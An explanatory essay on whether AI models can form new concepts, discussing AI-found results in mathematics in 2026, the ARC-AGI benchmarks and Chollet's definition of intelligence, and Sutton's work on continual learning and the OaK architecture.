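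Ruthenis thought that this trick explains everything language models do. The module for storing a variable would sit below one for solving arithmetic equations, then one for equations in general, then one for mathematical reasoning. Other trees of modules would cover physics, philosophy and literary analysis. Asked to ponder the meaning of life as Genghis Khan, a model would combine modules for the man, thirteenth-century thought and prose. The number of combinations is enormous, but on this account gradient descent makes all the modules in training, and the model cannot make new ones.

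Yadlowsky's lines and sine waves fit this picture well. The regression construction does too, since the prompt fills in *W* while the form of the rule stays the same. But Ruthenis conceded that filling slots can accomplish a lot. A model that has mastered a hundred board games may manage the next one, and perhaps there is a limited number of truly different kinds of problem. Ruthenis objected that this might still be a ruinously inefficient route to general intelligence.

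The argument also applies better to a single pass through the network than to a long piece of work. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out extended reasoning before they answer. Such a model can define an object, prove something about it and use the result many pages later. The definition never enters the weights, but it does the job of a new module while it remains in the model's context. As with Fodor's argument, the conclusion depends on how much the fixed part can express. A network that can follow any instructions it writes for itself does not need a slot for every idea in advance, though it may still be slow to find good ideas.

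Ruthenis doubted that any ordinary test could settle the matter. A model that learned a new game might only be blending games it knew, and the only definitive proof, inventing a new field of science on the spot, was too demanding a test. In the meantime, Ruthenis pointed to a feeling that the models' ideas were "stale" and to the absence of scientific breakthroughs.

### The span of existing ideas

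In 2024 another sceptic put a similar prediction in terms of linear algebra. The span of a set of arrows is every point you can reach by stretching them and joining them end to end. An arrow pointing north and one pointing east can reach any point on a flat field, but never a point above it. The sceptic held that neural networks can recombine all the ideas people have had, perhaps better than people can, but will not add a new direction. On this view, the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a language did add one. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, January 2026) likewise argued that AI lacked the creative power to go beyond mechanical recombination.

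The prediction depends on what counts as a basic idea. As the sceptic recognised, a chess program's new strategy is outside the span of known strategies but inside the span of legal moves. Every mathematical proof is an arrangement of familiar symbols, so no one's proof could be outside the span of those symbols. A useful test therefore has to treat the concepts and techniques that mathematicians already have as the basic ideas.

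One could control those by training a model on text that never mentions angular momentum, then giving it problems in which the idea would help. But it is hard to know what to remove, because the concept is tied to so much else in physics and mathematics. Unsolved problems are a rougher test, but at least their solutions cannot be in the training data. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a similar trial with ten research problems that their contributors had solved but whose solutions they had never posted online. For seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems, using models available in late May, produced an acceptable solution. We can learn more about ideas from the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, because mathematicians have examined how those solutions work.

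### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

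*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) verifies and simplifies the proof, which shows that for some fixed *ε* > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + *ε*) unit distances. The simplified version gives an explicit *ε* of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero refutes the conjecture.

Erdős's grid works because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways. Counting order and sign, there are 8 ways for 5, 16 for 65 (5 × 13) and 32 for 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17). Each way gives a step from one grid point to another, and for a given number all the steps have the same length. Shrinking the grid makes that length 1. Multiplying by more primes gives more steps, but it also makes the number larger, which requires a larger grid.

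The model's proof keeps the set of primes fixed and changes the number system. It replaces the grid with number systems of higher and higher degree, in which a single ordinary prime splits into more and more factors. These factors supply the extra steps. Finally, the proof projects the points back onto a plane.

Most of the ingredients were old. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build the infinite towers of number systems, and other mathematicians had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The counting argument resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Letting the degree grow without limit was new to this problem. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, explained why people were unlikely to try it. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's number system with another fixed one. Every fixed system gives the same bound, so that result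 doesn't suggest trying a sequence of them.

Thomas Bloom called the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's and noted that it brought no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar thought the model had shown "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of increasing the degree, but it seemed daunting and he made no progress. He warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Melanie Matchett Wood believed the right experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the proof, but that nothing would have prompted them to try.

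Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he expected a proof to need a major new idea. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, since someone without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. A ten-bit hint saves at most 1,024 attempts, and a forty-bit hint about a trillion. For the disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to let the degree increase while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that they would be much shorter than the hints for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a result on a closely related problem, which used several surprising ideas.

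This measure improves on the image of a span because it allows for degrees. Recombining known ideas can be easy or practically impossible, depending on how many choices someone has to get right. Gowers admitted he was speculating about the lengths, and he expected AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials that take *n* numbers and return *n* numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, no two nearby points can land on the same spot. The conjecture is that distant points can't either, and that another polynomial function reverses the first.

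On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer. They report that, by Alpöge's account, Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and the AI system Claude Fable had done work that led to the function. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, its three outputs are:

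- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the function maps the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes, but finding the function is harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao points out that a constant determinant requires up to 1,329 coefficients to be zero at once, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it.

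Tao's post also gives an explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs have the same product, which is why three points land on the same spot. If the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic, a small change to the pair cannot switch a root between them, so nearby pairs have different products. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of the space of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of slice works, but Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why.

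Factors, roots and slices are standard ideas, so the explanation needs no new concept. But the explanation came after the function, and we can't tell from it how the AI found the function. The example shows that combining old ideas can produce a result that looks miraculous even to an expert, which is more than the word "recombination" usually suggests.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that it does not always. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a flow that starts at rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time while its total energy stays bounded. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows.

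The force is the key to the method. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity *ν*, the equations give the force as

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²*u*.

One can therefore choose a flow that blows up and use the formula to calculate the force it would need, but this force will normally blow up too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a shrinking vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand. The terms on the right side of the formula grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

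Most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference to whether a blowup could happen. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force alone might be enough to break the equations. They built flows from an infinite cascade of layers, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both OpenAI and a separate team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relied heavily on this work, and that the remaining step was to make the force smooth. So the main change of viewpoint came from people, and the AI system completed a very difficult construction based on it.

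### New results and new concepts

None of the three cases contradicts the span prediction at the level of concepts. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that AI had not yet made the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. Tsimerman made the same distinction in a thought experiment that *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes. He imagined an oracle that could settle any statement but could not make definitions, so people would have to supply the concepts.

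The prediction still stands, partly because the kind of novelty it concerns is rare. Most human mathematicians also spend their careers applying and combining existing ideas, and people had failed to solve the unit distance problem in 80 years with the same ideas available. Tao treats theory building as separate from problem solving and at least as important, and these cases test only problem solving. Gowers guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories and formulating definitions too. Ruthenis's evidence from 2023, the lack of breakthroughs, no longer counts against language models. It is still unclear whether they can make new modules, but they can evidently do a great deal without the kind of novelty that Ruthenis thought essential.

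### What the models learned while they worked

The unit distance proof came from a single attempt, and people later improved its wording with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Alon and colleagues read the model's written reasoning. The model tried a wide range of ideas and spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. When it reached the crucial idea, it stopped searching widely and developed that idea methodically. Later steps could use whatever the model had learned by then about which approaches fail, because it was in the model's own text.

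*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that kept such lessons outside the model. It ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem for 15 rounds without internet access. The system saved partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round and used them to choose what to try next. It arrived at the central design of OpenAI's proof in a 22-page draft. The run came after OpenAI's result, so the people who set it up already knew that the conjecture was false. Still, the later rounds could clearly build on saved work that the first round didn't have.

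The Navier–Stokes work did this on a much larger scale. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof, and the search took 88 hours. OpenAI counts 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output on this problem, roughly 650 times what Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood. About 100 agents had earlier proved a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI put that result into the prompts of the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It also used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the other groups, so thousands of agents could use a lemma that one agent had proved.

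These lessons were passed on as text, but the weights also changed, because OpenAI was still training the model and moved the agents to a newer version partway through. OpenAI does not say that this training drew on the agents' findings. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If it did, some of what the agents seemed to discover while working from their prompts may already have been in the weights.

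A lesson in a prompt doesn't carry over to the next session unless someone supplies it again or trains a model on it. Mathematicians have long passed on what they learn in a similar way, by restating results, finding better proofs and working them into textbooks. Tao points out that the models trained on the output of this slow process. He also warns that proofs may now arrive faster than people can digest them. Later models would then train on many correct results but fewer of the clear theories that made these proofs possible.

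## ARC-AGI and the measurement of learning

When a language model solves an unfamiliar problem, it may have learned something on the spot or drawn on the enormous amount it had learned in training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence meant to distinguish these two cases, and a set of puzzles to test it. The test, now called ARC-AGI, has had three versions. AI systems failed each one at first and later came close to a perfect score.

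### Chollet's definition

Chollet argued that developers can give a program almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough data. A chess program's strength therefore reveals little about how well it would learn something else. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

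and a system's intelligence is the average over many tasks, weighted by how much people value them. Skill is performance on new cases after training. Generalization difficulty is how far the program needed for the new cases differs from the simplest one that would have handled the training cases. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant new information it received in training.

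Chollet expresses the last three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well. A prior of 0.1 means the system already contained a tenth of the solution. Experience can exceed 1, because when a slow learner needs the same lesson several times, each repetition counts.

Two hypothetical programs both win 90 per cent of their matches at a new board game. Program A started with little knowledge and learned quickly. Program B's designers built in many tricks, but it still needed a lot of practice.

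| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Result | 1.35 | 0.23 |

The two would tie in a tournament, but A scores six times as high on Chollet's measure. B's built-in tricks lower its score in two ways, by raising its priors and by leaving less of the solution for it to work out. Real systems are harder to score, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore recommended comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and reach the same level of skill, and asking which needed less experience.

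Chollet wanted such comparisons to control for knowledge about the world but not for built-in assumptions about how to learn, which he considered part of intelligence. This is close to the distinction between what has been learned and the learning machinery. He admitted that the boundary is partly subjective, since the brain's system for finding its way around could count as either.

Unlike Ruthenis, Chollet thought general intelligence was a matter of degree. He also rejected Legg and Hutter's universal scale, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, for example, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

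### A trained model as a static store

Chollet distinguished the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. A procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system in his sense. The finished network for one game is a skill program, which has skill but no intelligence of its own. He applied a similar idea to language models in a 2023 essay, comparing a model to a database of millions of small programs extracted from human writing, with the prompt as a query that retrieves one of them or a blend of several. The database doesn't change after training, so on this view a model will fail at any task that needs a program too different from those it holds.

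But a model with fixed weights can still gain new abilities through in-context learning. Chollet's own definition allows a skill program to have a working memory and to adapt to new situations within its task. A model that writes a new procedure into its working state, tests it and revises it is doing what he expects of an intelligent system, even if its weights never change.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run competitions on the test, has since narrowed the claim. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes models that answer without extended reasoning as limited to memorization and retrieval, but accepts that models that reason at length have some "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

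### The grid puzzles

The first version of the test has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids, 200 of which Chollet kept private. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the matching output. The solver must infer the rule and draw the exact output for a new input. The puzzles avoid words and learned symbols and rely only on knowledge that Chollet thought people are born with, such as basic counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and that agents pursue goals.

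In one of his puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A version with only one row, where R is red and B is blue, might look like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 2 | · B · · · R | · B R · · · |
| Test | · · R R · B | ? |

The answer is · · · R R B. Both examples also fit the rule "move red three cells towards blue", but in the test that rule would push red onto the blue cell and off the grid. People are unlikely to choose it because they expect objects to stop when they collide. They also see the two red cells as one object, although neither example contains an object of that size.

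The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, used program search to solve about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. It tried combinations of grid operations from a hand-written library until one reproduced all the examples. This search soon becomes impractical as the programs get longer. DreamCoder had dealt with this problem by adding to its own library, but hand-written libraries dominated the competition for three more years.

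The next jump came in 2024 from training at test time, which adjusts a model's weights separately for each puzzle:

1. Hide one of the examples and treat it as the test, then do the same with each of the others.
2. Rotate, reflect and recolour these practice puzzles to make more of them. Three examples and eight ways to turn or flip a grid give 24, even before recolouring.
3. Train the model on them for a few steps of gradient descent.
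4. Answer the real test, then discard the changes to the weights.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that this made a model up to six times as accurate as one with only ordinary training on such puzzles. The method brought the best competition score to 53.5 per cent. The static-store argument does not apply to this method, because what the model has stored changes with every puzzle.

Reasoning at length before answering produced a larger jump in scores. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when given far more computing power. GPT-4o, which answered without such reasoning, had scored about 5 per cent. A reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on many of the public puzzles.

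ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the first version's grids but combined several steps or rules in each puzzle. People took about five minutes to solve one, up from thirty seconds. o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. Its team trained a fairly small model on artificially generated puzzles, then again at test time.

In November 2026 ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 per cent. The competition results followed on December 4. Hamza Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent with a system that can run offline.

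### Practice on a test meant to prevent it

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for. But a computer can generate grid puzzles and check the answers, so a laboratory can have a model invent millions of them, solve them and train on the reasoning that worked. The Foundation believes the leading models have had such practice, whether or not their developers intended it. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's own colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

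Much smaller systems can solve many ARC puzzles with specialised preparation. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained from scratch only on ARC data. Training and testing took about four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76 per cent of a public set of the 2019 puzzles but only 17 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program search that used no neural network and solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

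In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and warned that unintelligent shortcuts might exist. Cognizant's network scores below the best people, but it does well enough to show that a program can solve many of the first set of puzzles without having any wider ability.

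### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in the earlier ones.

In the game cd82, one action rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that a small picture in the corner is the target, then reproduce it by lining up the container and dipping it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 failed. It had identified both actions by its sixth move but never combined them into a plan.

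Existing knowledge sometimes led to mistakes. GPT-5.5 mistook another game, about combinations of keys, for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves trying to hit bricks that were not there.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If a capable person finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent. The Foundation stops a run at five times the person's number of actions, where the score would be only 4 per cent. Later levels count for more.

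The Foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It also sets the human standard for each level using only the people who completed that level, so the standard represents a fairly good player rather than an average one.

At first, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled that in September. By then the results depended heavily on the software around the model:

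| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent, according to Faisal.

### Learning, contents or software

The standard setup lets a model leave notes for its next move but discards the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setups keep the reasoning and summarise it when it grows too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that general settings available to every customer are fair, while software built for the benchmark is not.

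That seems reasonable, because the adapted setups contain no knowledge of the games. They preserve the conclusions the model has reached so far, and a learner that keeps losing its conclusions will do worse.

Some software, however, is written with particular games in mind. Researchers at Duke University had access to three of the public games when they built a system around Opus 4.6. The system raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at zero on another game. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the researchers.

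The strongest evidence of learning is how GPT-6 Astra played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. The model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It formed these new contents during play, with no change to its weights. This is hard to describe as looking up an answer, even if the model learned in training how to make such rules.

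Other evidence suggests that some of the gains came from familiarity with this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

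The score counts only actions in the game, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from such training. Chollet's formula puts relevant knowledge from earlier training in the denominator, but the score leaves it out. A person who has never seen such a game and a model that has practised on a million similar ones could finish in the same number of moves and get the same score, as programs A and B did at the board game. The Foundation tries to limit this advantage by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones, but it cannot measure what a model already knows. The scores therefore show that the best models can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but not that they learn efficiently when their earlier training is also counted.

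People rely on prior knowledge to solve new problems. In Dubey's experiment, they took more than ten times as long to finish a video game when its familiar objects were disguised. The Foundation therefore drew too sharp a contrast when it argued in its report that AI systems can reason only where they have broad knowledge and a reliable way to check answers, whereas human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the subject.

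### Is the test too narrow?

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's ideas, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Small specialised programs did well on the first version, which supports this worry. The later versions are harder for such programs, but they still consist of short, self-contained problems with a definite answer.

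ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. It describes ARC-AGI-3 as a limited test in closed environments, according to ASCII.jp's report on GPT-6 Astra (2026). It has always presented the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, with new versions replacing old ones as the gap changes. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not only applying known ones. Each version is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but no single version can confirm Chollet's definition of general intelligence.

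All three versions also leave out learning that builds up from one task to the next. Chollet's formula assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, although he noted that one could extend it to lifelong learning. After a hundred of the games, a person would probably approach the next one differently, whereas a model with frozen weights would start it just as it started the first, unless someone gave it a record of the others.

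## Agents that keep learning after training

Richard Sutton considers it a basic defect that language models' weights are frozen after training. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work. Animals learn throughout their lives, and Sutton finds it odd that engineers confine learning to a training phase and then need a special name, "continual learning", for the ordinary kind of learning.

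### The Bitter Lesson

AI researchers have often put their own knowledge into their programs. Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this usually helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a simpler method that can use more computing power does better. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks search and learning win because they keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

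Sutton also argues in the essay that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to build in ideas such as space, objects or symmetry. He wants them to build learning machinery that can discover things as people do, rather than supply it with what people have already discovered.

Sutton's evidence is a selection of cases, and even the successes contain some human ideas. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same small patterns can appear anywhere in an image. AlphaZero was also given the rules of its games. The lesson therefore supports building in fewer human ideas, but it cannot mean building in none.

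In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They turned enormous computing power into ability, but he expects their dependence on human writing to limit them eventually. He estimated that fluent language makes up 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence.

### A world too big to learn in advance

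Khurram Javed, Sutton's former doctoral student, wrote up the main argument for learning during use, which he and Sutton call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Two equally complex minds, for instance, cannot each hold a complete model of the other. An agent must therefore rely on approximations, and those that work well in its present surroundings may work badly elsewhere. *The World Is Bigger!* treats the agent as part of the environment it is trying to learn, so the agent cannot model that environment completely, however large it grows.

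The two men also used this argument against training on simulated data. Javed gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. To generate the right training data, engineers would first have to understand echolocation themselves. Their interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that the engineers had probably needed to keep finding and correcting errors in the simulation. He wanted the agent to build and correct its own simulation.

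The hypothesis is a good reason to expect that a useful agent must learn something after release. How much it must learn, and whether that learning has to change its weights, are separate questions. A model that starts with broad knowledge can also adapt to its part of the world by keeping notes.

### How OaK forms concepts

Sutton's design for an agent that never stops learning is called OaK, for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until one reaches it. The knowledge consists of predictions about what each option leads to. In *The Oak Architecture*, an abstract for the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Sutton specifies that every component learns all the time and that each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent creates new abstractions in five steps:

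1. Feature construction: it forms a new feature, a number that measures something about its situation, such as whether a bell is ringing.
2. Subtask: it sets itself the problem of making that feature high without giving up too much reward.
3. Option: it learns a way of behaving that solves the subtask.
4. Model: it learns where the option usually ends and how much reward it brings on the way.
5. Planning: it works out the results of sequences of options, which is much quicker than considering every small movement.

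The agent can then build new features from those that proved useful, so each round can start from a higher level than the last.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the last four steps in a small grid world. Two rooms are joined by a doorway, and reaching a goal in the second room earns 1 point. Between the starting point and the doorway lies a patch where every step costs 1 point. The feature *x* is 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. For the subtask, stopping in a state *s* is worth

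*z*(*s*) = *v*(*s*) + (*b* − *w*) *x*(*s*),

where *v*(*s*) is the reward the agent currently expects from that state, *w* is the feature's present weight in that estimate, and *b* is one of the highest weights it has had. Here *b* is 1. If the agent knows nothing yet, *v* and *w* are 0, so stopping in the doorway is worth 1 point. A single step through the costly patch would cancel that, and the agent learns to walk round it.

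In an older kind of subtask, the only goal is to reach the doorway by the shortest path, which leads straight through the patch. The researchers gave a planner accurate models of both options. Compared with planning by single steps alone, it found the best route much faster with the option that went round the patch, but more slowly with the shortest-path option.

But the researchers chose the doorway as the feature, and finding good features is one of the hardest parts of the design. *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary (2025)* lists it as one of two main gaps, along with reliable continual learning in deep networks. Existing methods mostly propose features and test them. Tintner asked who supplies a learner's options. In OaK, the agent makes its own, but this depends on a feature generator that nobody yet knows how to build well. Lenat had found that Eurisko's most general methods of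 this kind seldom produced anything useful.

Sutton also said in 2026 that no program had learned a model of its world and planned with it, although MuZero had done so in 2019. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the program discovers for itself. That version is easier to defend, because MuZero looks ahead one action at a time.

### Oak Lab

In 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab in Toronto. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, their "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion weights that can learn and plan on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed said this is impossible today, because keeping a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts alone, but he expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculated that if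 efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts now would need 20 then. His calculation assumes that hardware keeps improving at that rate and that somebody can build the 2,000-watt agent.

The lab's first research post is about noise in data. Standard gradient descent adjusts all the weights in response to every error, so a network partly learns accidents in its data. Sutton's IDBD algorithm of 1992 gives each weight its own step size. The algorithm raises a weight's step size when recent errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction and lowers it when the pushes cancel out. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that a new version for neural networks, NetworkIDBD, learned the real pattern in tests where noise kept the standard method from learning it. NetworkIDBD learns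 from each experience once, without storing or replaying data.

These are early results, and Sutton spoke of having "a vision and inklings" of how to carry out all the steps. There is also evidence against some of his criticism of other systems. He argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. But the month before, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture after trying and rejecting many approaches.

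### Catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network learns something new, it may lose what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights can show how it happens. The network must predict whether an animal can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a robin, its answer is the "bird" weight. For a penguin, its answer is the sum of the "bird" and "penguin" weights.

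| | Bird weight | Penguin weight | Answer for a robin | Answer for a penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on robins | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After training on penguins | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ideal weights | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Some values of the two weights would give correct answers to both questions, but the network doesn't find them. Both weights contribute equally to the mistake about penguins, so gradient descent changes both equally and spoils the answer for robins.

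Training on robins and then penguins again would halve the remaining error, and further rounds would bring the weights as close to ideal as one likes. Engineers often do something similar by mixing old data with new, but they must then keep the old data and use computing power to train on it. Freezing the bird weight would also work perfectly here, but a network with all its old weights frozen could never correct an old mistake.

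Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", and the first part of his cure is to give each weight its own step size. If the bird weight moved a tenth as fast as the penguin weight, the answer for a robin would fall only to 0.91. But the learner would have to discover which weights to protect, and common training methods do this poorly. *Position (2026)*, which argues for continual learning in deployed systems, cites evidence that two popular methods, Adam and RMSProp, fail to adapt step sizes properly even in a simple continual problem.

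Learning new facts can severely damage a language model's older knowledge. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested its older general knowledge. Its score fell by 89 per cent when training could change all the weights. They then gave a model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This model learned the new facts as well, but its score fell by only 11 per cent.

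### Loss of plasticity

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, measured this with labelled photographs from ImageNet. Pairing 1,000 classes of object gives about half a million tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 others. The same network was then trained on another pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores meant that the network was losing its ability to learn.

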